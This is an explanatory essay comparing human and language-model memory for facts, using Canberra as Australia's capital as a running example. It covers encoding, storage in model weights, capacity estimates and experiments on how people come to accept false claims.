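# How People and Language Models Store Facts: Encoding, Source Evaluation, Recall and Correction

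## What it means to store a fact, and what would count as a difference in kind

Memory for facts is the part of human memory that holds statements about the world, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also produce that statement without looking it up. People disagree about whether the two abilities differ in kind or only in degree. Part of the difficulty is that "memory" refers to several systems in a person and several places in a model, so two writers who disagree may be comparing different pairs of these.

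### One fact in a person's memory

Psychologists divide remembering into three processes. Encoding turns what a person perceives into a form the brain can keep, storage retains it, and retrieval brings it back to awareness. The survey *From Human Memory to AI Memory* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds consolidation, the gradual stabilising of a new memory, and describes reconsolidation, in which a memory that has just been recalled becomes unstable again and open to change.

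Suppose a pupil hears in a geography lesson that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney. She is more likely to remember this if she connects it with something she already knows than if she attends only to the sound of the sentence. Weeks later, she may have to recall the name from the question alone or recognise it in a list. The Psychonomic Society's *When Burkina Faso does not prevent birds from flying backwards* describes an experiment in which people chose the capital from Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Brisbane. Someone who picks Canberra from that list might still be unable to recall the name unaided. If the pupil cannot recall it, she may never have attended to the sentence, the memory may have faded, or the more familiar "Sydney" may have interfered with recall.

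The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory, and most later work rests on that distinction. Episodic memory is memory of a particular event, with its time, place and participants. Semantic memory is general knowledge held apart from the occasion on which a person learned it. A pupil who remembers learning that Canberra is the capital of Australia, including the classroom and the map on the wall, has an episodic memory. If ten years later she remembers only the fact, her memory is semantic. Tulving also associated the two with different kinds of awareness, which the review *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* describes as knowing and self-knowing.

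*Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* recounts that he offered the distinction as a "pretheoretical" first step in ordering a young field's observations. He did not mean it to be sharp. *Context Size and Set Size Effects* describes a case that can involve both kinds of memory. Someone who has just learned that "Hund" is German for "dog" may retrieve the word, the moment of learning it, or a blend of both. The paper suggests that in many cases episodic and semantic memory differ "not in kind but in degree and function". Opinion is therefore divided over whether the difference is one of kind or degree even within human memory.

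Brain injury gives the best evidence that a person can know facts without remembering episodes. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) centres on Jon, who suffered severe damage around birth to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that binds the elements of an event together. Jon often visited the researchers' laboratory by underground train. One day the station lift was out of order and he climbed 171 steps to the street, yet when he arrived he said he had taken the lift. When the researchers asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" He knew how his journeys usually went but had no memory of that day's journey. Eighteen patients with the same condition had a mean intelligence score of 95, close to the population average of 100, and a mean memory score of 61, against 108 for the comparison group. They did very well on tests of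 vocabulary and of associations between words and pictures.

These cases are hard to reconcile with the usual account of how facts form, in which the hippocampus first helps store an episode and the outer layers of the brain later retain its gist, but they do not overturn it. A woman known as PS, who suffered comparable damage at the age of 40, kept her old vocabulary but did poorly on words and celebrities that had appeared since. After watching old newsreels once, Jon recalled much less than his controls did. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* also cites work that disputes how normally such patients learn facts. Even so, Jon has learned a great many facts while remembering very little of the occasions on which he learned them. So a system that has no memory of episodes may still store facts in something like the way a person does.

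### The same fact in a model's training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability of each possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each of its simple processing units acts on others. A large model has many billions of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers determine these weights in stages.

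In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model spends weeks or months learning to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Its weights start out random, so after "The capital of Australia is" it gives "Canberra" no better chance than any other token. The text contains that sentence or its equivalents many times, in encyclopaedias, school pages and news reports, and presumably some pages that name Sydney. Each time, training adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that followed more probable. The model learns the fact gradually, and it stores the fact in the same weights it uses to predict everything else, not in a separate entry for Australia.

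Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of text. They use fine-tuning, together with methods that reward good answers and penalise bad ones, to turn a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions. When a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model's layers of units process the question and give "Canberra" as the most probable continuation, which the program prints.

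Training roughly corresponds to encoding, the weights to storage, and producing an answer to retrieval. What a model can state without being given a document is its parametric knowledge, though it is unclear whether "knowledge" is the right word. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether a model has mastered what it can repeat, and lists what researchers would have to check: whether the fact is correct, where the model stores it, whether they can change it precisely, and whether related facts stay consistent after the change.

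Models also make retrieval errors. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reproduces the reasoning of a small model that was asked which city the Sydney Opera House is in. While listing Australian cities, the model called Sydney "the capital" (which is true of New South Wales, though the context suggests Australia), and it concluded that the Opera House is in Petersham. Many people also think Sydney is the capital of Australia, but few would place the Opera House in Petersham.

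### Three places where a model can hold information

The answer "Canberra" can come from a model's weights, its context or an external store, which *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes. The weights hold a compressed and imperfect residue of the training text and stay fixed while people use the model. The context is the text the model is currently reading, including the question, the conversation so far and any document that the user or the software has added, and it guides the answer. An external store is a database, a user profile or a collection of documents outside the model, from which software copies selected passages into the context.

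*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) tested how models answer when their weights and context conflict. It placed a false statement before a question, for example saying that the capital of Poland is London before asking for Poland's capital. The reply "Warsaw" indicated that the model had used its weights, and "London" that it had used the context. The paper built 62,992 such pairings from 248 countries and their capitals, and the models gave one of the two expected cities at least 80 per cent of the time. A model that answers "London" has not lost the stored fact that the capital is Warsaw, and would presumably answer correctly without the false statement.

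Most of what users call a chatbot's memory is in the external store. According to Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, ChatGPT gained such a feature in early 2024, and Gemini, Claude and Copilot have since added their own. One user who had mentioned his wife in earlier conversations had to tell the chatbot that they had separated, because otherwise it would have included her in a trip he was planning. The outdated information was in a saved note, and correcting it required no training.

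| Place | How "Canberra" gets there | How long it lasts | Human system that Wu and colleagues pair with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Pretraining and fine-tuning on many documents | Until someone trains or edits the model again | Semantic memory |
| Context | A user or the software puts the text in front of the model | While the text remains in the conversation | Working memory, which keeps in mind what a person is dealing with at the moment |
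| External store | Software saves a document, profile or log | Until someone changes or deletes the entry | Episodic memory, for records of past conversations |

### Which store stands opposite which human memory

The pairings in the last column are common but not universal. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) also pairs the weights with abstract long-term memory and the context with working memory. Writers on agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, often classify memory differently. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates semantic memory with a rule about replacing damaged goods, which an agent derives from hundreds of return requests and later loads into its context. In this usage, semantic memory can be an entry in an external store, and the weights need not change. *Learning to Remember* (2026) classifies both changes to the weights and the temporary internal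 states that a model computes from its context as parametric memory.

Much of the argument about whether models can learn after training depends on what is compared with a person. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, argues that models cannot build up knowledge as they go, because a chat does not alter the weights and they have nothing that does the job of the hippocampus. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes the opposing bet that nobody would need to change the weights if the context could hold six months of working experience. Both claims could be true, because the first compares a person with the weights alone and the second includes the context.

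Human semantic memory is the closest match to a language model's weights in how facts are stored. Both hold general knowledge separate from the occasions on which it was learned, and both can supply it without a document to consult. Context is more like a page in the reader's hand, and an external store is more like a notebook, though the boundary is less clear when software fetches the right page without being asked.

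*From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) presents an argument rather than an experiment, and defines its terms separately for brains and language models. Brains have episodic memory of lived experience, groups of neurons recruited during learning, and the reactivation of those neurons. Models have parametric knowledge, information in the context, and temporary internal states, and the larger systems around them have external memory. The paper states that these definitions "do not imply equivalent mechanisms", and it does not match parts of a model to parts of the brain. Instead, it compares the two using four questions that researchers can ask about either: where it represents information, how a partial cue retrieves fuller information, how new information gets in, and what happens when an experimenter intervenes.

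Salehjahromi and colleagues state that models have no lived episodic memory, meaning memory of personally experienced events with their sensory, spatial, temporal and emotional setting. They add that a person's recall reconstructs an event, while a model may produce an answer from statistical associations. This contrast is less relevant to how facts are stored, since an adult who names Canberra as Australia's capital is usually not reconstructing a lesson either. The paper's main table covers experimental access to memory. Researchers have made lasting, targeted changes to a single association in models, have only partly done so in rodents, and have not done so in people or macaques. No one has deleted a single memory in any of them without disturbing related knowledge.

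### Three tests for a difference in kind

Two systems differ in kind if one performs an operation that the other lacks and would not gain from more data or a larger model. Even large differences in size or speed are differences of degree. For example, Transformer suggests that a model may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people, and Patel estimates that a model is a millionth as efficient as a person at learning from examples, though both figures are rough.

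The definition leads to three tests. One is whether either system performs an operation that the other does not perform at all. The answer depends on how one describes the operation. A useful description is broader than "reactivating hippocampal neurons", which excludes every machine by definition, but narrower than "producing an output from an input", which excludes nothing. Examples include recovering a fact from a partial cue, which both systems do, and remembering the event at which one learned it, which only people do on Salehjahromi and colleagues' account.

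When both systems perform an operation, a further test is whether they fail at it in different ways. People forget gradually. According to the article "Transformer", new training can suddenly and completely wipe out what a network held before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The article also notes that developers routinely adjust finished models with further training, so the loss in practice cannot be as total as that description suggests. Different errors point to different machinery, but they are weaker evidence than a missing operation. For example, Jon's errors differ from other people's, yet Elward and Vargha-Khadem still credit him with ordinary semantic memory.

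The remaining test is whether more data, a larger model or an added component would remove the gap. Size did not help in one experiment, reported in *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The experimenters gave nine models an estimate of how often a yes-or-no event occurs, then showed them new observations. The size of a model's revision shows how much evidence it treats the estimate as resting on. If someone has seen *n* tosses of a coin, a fraction *p* of them heads, one more head should raise their estimate by (1 − *p*)/(*n* + 1), so a person who has seen 64 tosses should revise far less than a person who has seen nine. When the models had the full record of 64 observations, they revised their estimates as if they had seen between 20 and 53. When they had only a summary of the counts, the range was 9 to 151. The largest model, about fifty times the size of the smallest,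 came no closer to 64. The experimenters set these beliefs, and facts from pretraining may behave differently.

A gap between people and language models that remains as models get larger may still close when someone adds a component, such as a database. Whether the gap is a difference in kind then depends on what counts as the system. If only the database closes it, the difference in kind holds for the model alone but not for the model and database together.

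Some differences between people and language models may also reflect present practice more than fixed limits of the technology. One example may be that a model's weights stay frozen while it is in use, which seems a basic contrast with people. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself, without training, and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on unseen problems. According to the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the tasks were in mathematics, three smaller versions of the model made no edit or damaged themselves, and the newspaper had found no independent replication by late November 2026. A better score in mathematics also does not show that a model could add a single new fact, such as a change of capital, to its own weights.

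*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) represents one of two broad views, that people and language models differ in kind because people ground what they know in lived experience and in concepts, while models have only statistical associations learned from language. The other view, which fits the parallels that Wu and colleagues draw, is that people and models both encode, store and retrieve facts but carry out these functions differently.

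## How people and models take in a fact

Learning that Canberra is the capital of Australia changes connections between cells in a pupil's brain, or some of the weights in a language model. The pupil may need only one lesson, while the model is usually trained on many documents that state the fact. Much of this difference comes from how each keeps new learning from damaging existing knowledge.

### From hearing a fact to keeping it

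How the pupil processes the sentence affects whether she remembers it. The psychologists Fergus Craik and Robert Lockhart proposed in 1972 that people remember a word better the more deeply they process it, attending to its meaning and not only to its look or sound. In experiments that Craik and Tulving published in 1975, people answered one question about each word they saw: whether it was in capital letters, rhymed with another word, or fitted into a sentence. They later recognised far more of the words they had tried to fit into a sentence than of the others. Critics objected that nobody could measure depth independently of the memory it was supposed to explain. Even so, the experiments show that seeing a word does not ensure that people will remember it.

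McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, describe an experience as a pattern of activity across the neocortex, the brain's outer layers. In their account, the hippocampus receives a compressed version of this pattern, and connections among the active cells there strengthen quickly, so that part of the pattern can later bring back the rest. Hearing "Australia" can then bring back "Canberra", and perhaps the map on the classroom wall. Only a small share of hippocampal cells fire at any time. O'Reilly and Norman explain in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory* that this reduces the overlap between memories, so two similar lessons can stay separate.

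The neocortex also changes during the lesson, but too little to support recall. It changes a little more each time the hippocampus brings the pattern back, which can happen while the pupil is recalling the fact, resting or asleep. These changes may add up until she no longer needs the hippocampus to recall the fact. On this account, an episode becomes a fact because the changes accumulate only for the parts that recur. McClelland and colleagues give the example of someone who heard Neil Armstrong's words from the Moon while at a grandfather's birthday party. If the words come up again in many settings without the party, the neocortex retains only the words.

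Recordings from rats support a role for sleep in memory. Wilson and McNaughton followed 50 to 100 hippocampal cells at once while rats explored a space. The cells' joint firing pattern reappeared when the rats later rested or slept in a different apparatus, but it had not appeared when they slept before exploring. McClelland and colleagues acknowledge that there was little direct evidence that the same patterns returned in the neocortex. In 1924, John Jenkins and Karl Dallenbach found that two students recalled more nonsense syllables after sleeping than after the same number of hours awake, although the students may simply have formed fewer new impressions during sleep that would interfere with the memory.

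Damage to the hippocampus gives stronger evidence that memories come to depend on other parts of the brain. Rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of a frightening experience showed no sign of remembering where it had happened, while rats that lost it later did much better. If memories only faded with time, the longer delay should have made the rats' memory worse. In some people, severe damage has erased memories going back 15 years or more.

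### Why the brain might need two learning systems

Researchers call this account complementary learning systems theory. It has to explain why the neocortex does not learn quickly by itself, and McClelland and colleagues found an answer in artificial neural networks that store everything in one set of connections.

In one test, people learn a list of word pairs, such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", and then a second list that pairs "locomotive" with "banana". After learning the second list as well as they can, they still recall more than half of the first. When Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave a neural network this task in 1989, it lost virtually the whole first list before it got any of the second right. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and developers of language models also worry about it. It happens because the same connections that produced "dishtowel" must now produce "banana".

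McClelland and colleagues then used a small network that had learned facts about plants and animals, including that robins and canaries can fly. They taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. When they trained the network on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but began to produce the penguin's abilities for other animals, and to a lesser extent for plants. When they mixed the penguin in with the older facts, it learned about the penguin more slowly, but with hardly any damage to what it already knew. A brain that must retain general knowledge and also remember this morning's lesson therefore benefits from a fast store that can feed new material to a slow one a little at a time.

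Existing knowledge can speed this up. Psychologists call an organised body of such knowledge a schema. If the same kind of network has already learned about robins and canaries and is then taught only that a sparrow is a bird, it also gives the right answers about what a sparrow has and can do, wherever robins and canaries agree. *Schemas and Memory Consolidation* (Tse and colleagues, 2007) reported a similar benefit in rats. The rats had spent weeks learning which flavour of food lay at which place in an arena. They then learned new pairs of flavour and place in a single trial, and two days later they no longer needed the hippocampus to remember them. The neocortex can apparently learn fast when a new fact fits existing knowledge, so the division into a fast and a slow system holds best for facts that do not fit.

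### What one token does to a model's weights

A language model has no separate fast store. In pretraining, every change to its weights comes from the same calculation, which can be worked through for a single token. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the next token is "Canberra", treated here as one token. The model computes a score for every token *j* in its vocabulary, called a logit and written *z*ⱼ, and turns these scores into probabilities:

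*p*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

Let *p* be the probability of the token that actually follows, and *z* its logit. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

*L* = −log *p* = −*z* + log Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a logit changes. Differentiating the first term with respect to *z* gives −1, and differentiating the second gives exp(*z*) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ), which is *p* again. The gradient on the correct token's logit is therefore *p* − 1, and the gradient on any other token's logit is that token's probability. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the logit of "Canberra" up and all the others down, by equal total amounts. Applying the chain rule of calculus backward through the layers then gives the gradient for every weight that contributed.

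If the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.91 and the gradient on the token's logit is −0.98. If it gave "Canberra" 0.9, the loss is 0.105 and the gradient is −0.10, almost ten times smaller. The size of the step therefore depends on how unexpected the token was, but practical training methods average over many passages and rescale the gradients, so the final change to a weight is not exactly proportional to the surprise.

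The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.02, and is then trained on a page that wrongly names Sydney. The gradient is −0.98 on "Sydney" and +0.90 on "Canberra", so this page changes the model much more than a correct page, which gives a gradient of only −0.10 on "Canberra". The correct answer stays more probable only if more pages give it. If nine in ten pages with this wording say "Canberra", the gradients on it average to zero when its probability reaches 0.9, because 0.9 × (−0.10) + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0. The model's probabilities therefore come to match the proportions in its training text. People also compare a new claim with what they already know, though not always carefully.

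The formula has no term for the speaker either, so the speaker matters only if the text gives some sign of who it is. In "The Australian embassy writes that the capital is", the embassy's name is part of the preceding text, so the model can learn to predict a different continuation than it would if the text named a careless travel blog.

Animals also learn from surprise. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that an animal learns from an event in proportion to the gap between what happened and what it expected, which has the same form as 1 − *p*. The size of the learning step is therefore unlikely to reveal a difference in kind between people and models. A more promising difference is that training a model includes no check on whether the text is true.

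### Where in a model the fact ends up

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks whose layers have two main parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token's position separately. Geva and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that the feed-forward layers store associations. If *x* is the list of numbers that represents the text so far, the layer's output is

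output = Σᵢ *f*(*k*ᵢ · *x*) *v*ᵢ

Each key *k*ᵢ is a list of weights that responds to a pattern in the input, and the function *f* turns the strength of the match into an activation. Each value *v*ᵢ is a list of weights that the layer adds to its output in proportion to that activation. For "The capital of Australia is", keys that respond to Australia and to capitals would become active, and their values would together raise the probability of "Canberra". *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same equation and calls the memory reading "one interpretation" of it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) intervened on models' internal activity and identified the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network as the main store of facts.

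A later survey, *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), cites a hypothesis that unrelated facts can share the same keys because matching is imprecise. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) found that models without feed-forward layers could store nearly as many facts as ordinary ones after enough training. So feed-forward layers may be the usual place where facts are stored, but not the only possible one.

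Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe another arrangement in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. An embedding is the list of numbers a model first uses to represent a token. In their small, one-layer models, the embedding of a subject such as Australia comes to contain all of the subject's attributes added together, and the feed-forward layer picks out the one needed to answer the question. To test this, they froze a trained feed-forward layer, invented a new set of facts and wrote them into the embeddings. The frozen layer answered many questions about facts it had never trained on, which a table of stored answers could not do. When the models were too small for the facts, 78 to 84 per cent of their errors gave a different attribute of the right subject, as if a model gave Australia's currency when asked for its capital.

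A different experiment favours the older view. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained one-layer models on random sequences of ones and zeros and then on a fresh set, after which the models could no longer reproduce the first. Putting back the old feed-forward weights while keeping the new attention weights restored part of what the models had lost. Both findings can be right, because a one or a zero has no attributes of its own for an embedding to hold. In full-sized language models, Ravfogel and colleagues could show only that a simple calculation often recovers a subject's attributes from the model's internal state, most easily between half and four-fifths of the way through the layers. This correlation does not establish that the model uses the information in this way.

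### How much a model can hold

Researchers measure storage in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question, and picking one capital out of 248 takes about eight. A table of *K* facts with *V* possible answers each therefore contains *K* log₂ *V* bits. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes hand-built feed-forward layers whose size grows in proportion to this number. According to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), several studies have found that ordinary training does about as well.

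In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measure a model's memory by how much it can shorten a text. A token to which the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to write down, so "Canberra" takes 5.6 bits at a probability of 0.02 and only 0.15 bits at 0.9. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so any shortening must come from memory. The models held about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight. Doubling the number of binary digits used to store each weight raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83. The models in that comparison had at most about seven million weights.

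Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies that gave facts such as a person's birthday, university and employer. The models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the rest of a model unchanged.

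| Work | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | About 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact presented 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | The same, each fact presented 100 times | 1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random ones and zeros, some sequences much more common than others | 0.5 to 1 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
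| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random sequences, in an adapter | At least 2 in one model |

The figures differ partly because researchers count differently. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, count a sequence only when the model predicts 90 per cent of it correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure is probably the most useful for facts, because they used English sentences and counted information that a model can also use to answer questions. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult's long-term memory holds around a billion bits. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that models can store far more information than people.

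A model cannot store all of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights, which take up about 32 gigabytes, trained on about 7,000 gigabytes of text. In their experiments with real text, models memorised particular passages until they reached capacity, then lost some of that detail as they learned general patterns. In McClelland and colleagues' theory, the neocortex also keeps what many experiences share and loses most of the particulars.

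### Which facts get in

How often a fact appears in the training text is the best-documented influence on whether a model retains it. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public. They counted the documents that contained both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris". The logarithm of this count correlated strongly with the chance of a correct answer (*r* = 0.93). In English, the best single cut-off was 108 documents, and predicting that the model would know the facts above it and not the rest was right 82 per cent of the time. The cut-off does not show how many times a model must see a fact to learn it, because a document can contain both names without stating the fact.

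The model learned common facts early. Its accuracy in English reached about 80 per cent after about 209 billion tokens and hardly improved over the following 1.5 trillion. It often could not give a fact in another language even when it could give it in English. Liu and colleagues contrast this with bilingual people, who recall a fact more easily in the language in which they learned it but can usually give it in the other. Some rare facts, mostly those involving names, did carry over from English.

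Larger models retain rarer facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 93 models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size, and newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size, although they were much better at reasoning. Li's explanation is that a model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem but has to store an arbitrary date. However, Li discarded questions that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one answered correctly, which presumably makes the link with size look tidier than it is.

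A reader skips the dull parts of a page and stops at a sentence that matters to her, whereas pretraining computes a loss for every token, including those in advertisements and menus. Training on junk text can reduce how many useful facts a model stores. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven-eighths of the training text was junk, and the model's capacity for useful facts fell to a twentieth of what it had been without junk, even though each fact appeared 100 times. The drop was much smaller when each fact appeared 1,000 times. With 100 appearances, putting a fixed marker in front of the useful text raised the capacity to half of what it had been without junk, so a model can learn to favour labelled text.

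### Repetition and forgetting

The theory of complementary learning systems implies that a person's neocortex, like a language model, needs many repetitions to learn a fact. The pupil hears about Canberra once, and her hippocampus then supplies further repetitions through recall and sleep, whereas a model gets all of its repetitions from its training data. People appear to learn from one example and models from hundreds partly because this comparison counts only the person's lessons and omits the repetitions inside her brain.

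A transformer can also learn from a single presentation. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 digits each. The models needed fewer presentations to learn sequences introduced later in training than those introduced at the start. When the experimenters replaced the whole set with a new one, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million weights, learned some of the new sequences after one presentation. Its attention heads had learned a general way of telling sequences apart, which made each new one easier to store. Because the sequences were random, earlier ones could not have helped the model guess later ones. A human schema, by contrast, helps people learn facts that fit it. Models might also learn sentences about the world differently from random digits.

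The same models then lost the first set completely. They had learned quickly with a single set of weights, and they suffered the damage that McClelland and colleagues say the brain avoids by having two systems. Developers avoid much of this damage in pretraining by mixing the pages about Canberra with billions of others. Replay is another way to mix training material. According to Dharshan Kumaran of the AI company DeepMind, quoted in Research & Development World, networks learned to play computer games as well as people partly by storing recent stretches of play and training on them again in mixed order, an idea inspired by complementary learning systems theory.

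This affects whether people and models differ fundamentally in how they take in a fact. A model trained in the usual way has no component that learns a fact in one go, keeps it separate and gradually trains the rest of the model on it. Making the model larger would not obviously provide one, but the game-playing networks suggest that an added component can do this. On present evidence, the difference holds for the weights alone and is much weaker for a system that also stores facts and retrains on them.

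### Using a book as a prompt for thought

In an October 2025 interview with Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that when he reads a book, he uses the text as a set of prompts for thinking and for talking with friends, and gains knowledge by working on the material. A model in pretraining, by contrast, only predicts the next token. Karpathy wanted a stage in which the model would think through the material and reconcile it with what it has already learned. His view resembles Craik and Lockhart's idea that memory depends on what the learner does with a text.

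Developers can imitate part of this by changing the text. In an earlier study from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model trained on only one wording of each biography could reproduce it but failed most questions about the person. When the training text described each person in several ways, the model could answer such questions. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a small collection of documents. They had a language model pick out the people, places and ideas in each document and write new passages about how these relate, then trained another model on the passages. That model could answer many more questions about the documents without having them in its context, and did better than one trained on simple paraphrases.

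These results suggest that elaboration helps models for some of the same reasons it helps people, since it gives the learner more routes to a fact. They also make the gap Karpathy described look less like a difference in kind, because changing the training text narrows it. However, Karpathy warned that models produce much less varied text than people do, so repeatedly training a model on its own reflections makes it worse. Another problem is that a reader who thinks about a doubtful claim may reject it, while a program that rewrites the claim in 20 ways gives the model 20 more chances to store it.

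## What people check before they accept a claim

People evaluate claims by comparing them with what they already know, often quickly and without intending to. But understanding a claim is usually enough to leave some trace of it in memory before the evaluation is finished, and the evaluation mainly affects whether a person later treats the claim as true. This check works worst on subjects the person knows nothing about, and repetition makes a claim more convincing even when the person knows it is false. A language model's training includes no such check, and how much that matters depends partly on how well the human check works.

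### Understanding a claim and believing it

Descartes thought that a person first understands an idea and then decides whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea already involves accepting it, so a person can reject it only by thinking further. Suppose a classmate tells the pupil that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If Descartes is right, she neither believes nor disbelieves the claim until she has considered it. If Spinoza is right, she believes it, perhaps only for a moment, until she works out that it is wrong.

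*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares the two kinds of mind to two libraries. In Descartes' library, the librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction, so a book without a tag is one she has not read. In Spinoza's library, the librarian tags only the fiction. This saves work if most of the books are nonfiction, but a novel she has not yet read looks like nonfiction. Once both librarians had finished tagging, they would give the same answers about the books. If someone interrupted them before they had tagged a new novel, Descartes' librarian would say that she did not know what it was, while Spinoza's would say that it was nonfiction.

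Most people feel that they can consider an idea without believing it, which supports Descartes's view. Gilbert and colleagues reply that people believe what they see without checking it first. A driver who sees a dog lying in the road swerves without asking whether the dog is real. If the ability to understand speech evolved from perception, people might accept what they hear in the same way.

### Interrupting people who have just learned that a claim is false

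To test this, Gilbert and colleagues told 35 students that they would learn Hopi words, which were actually invented. Each student read 28 statements, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", and after most of them the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after this word, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. Later the students answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" They could also reply that they had never seen the statement, or had never learned whether it was true.

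The interruption hardly affected memory for true statements. Students correctly identified 55 per cent of these without an interruption and 58 per cent with one. They correctly identified 55 per cent of false statements without an interruption, but only 35 per cent with one. They called 33 per cent of the interrupted false statements true, compared with 21 per cent of the uninterrupted ones. Interruption did not make them call more true statements false.

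The test also included statements that none of the students had seen. When students wrongly thought they recognised one of these, they called it false more often than true, which suggests that they were not just guessing "true" whenever they were unsure. The small amount of data is a more serious weakness. Each student saw only two interrupted false statements, and the rise from 21 to 33 per cent narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .067, where the usual threshold is .05).

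In a second experiment, twenty women watched videotapes of smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy. An interruption reduced correct memory of the false smiles from 65 to 35 per cent and again did not harm memory of the real ones. Learning beforehand that a smile was false did not help the women. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people cannot choose to start from disbelief. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 18 usable participants, each of whom saw only one interrupted false smile with a warning beforehand and one without.

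In a third experiment, students learned 20 facts about an imaginary animal called the glark, then judged new statements about it. They had sometimes speed-read a statement about ten seconds before judging it. Speed-reading false statements lowered the share they judged correctly from 83.1 to 75.5 per cent, and speed-reading true ones raised it from 91.6 to 95.9 per cent. When they judged a false statement twice, they did better the second time. Reading without judging therefore seems to have caused the drop in accuracy on false statements, although repetition, which tends to make any statement more believable, could also explain the result.

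In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone moved from invented words to decisions with apparent consequences. People acted as judges and read two crime reports in which true statements were in black and false ones in red. The false statements made the crime worse in one report (Marsh and Yang (2017) give the example "The robber had a gun") and less serious in the other. Half the participants had to search for a digit while they read. The false statements had a larger influence on the prison terms these distracted readers recommended than on those the other readers recommended, and the effect was large. In another experiment, time pressure had a similar influence on how much people liked a student they had read false information about.

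Spinoza's account is still influential. For example, *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* applies it to people who read health advice online under stress or time pressure and may never reach the stage where they could reject a false claim.

### What people do when they know something relevant

Someone who learns that a twyrin is not a doctor can remember little except the original statement and the fact that it is wrong. In *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) suspected that this explained the results. Learning that an everyday statement is false usually tells the listener more. A person who learns that George does not own a television can remember him as unusual, or perhaps bookish, without having to remember the false statement and that it was false.

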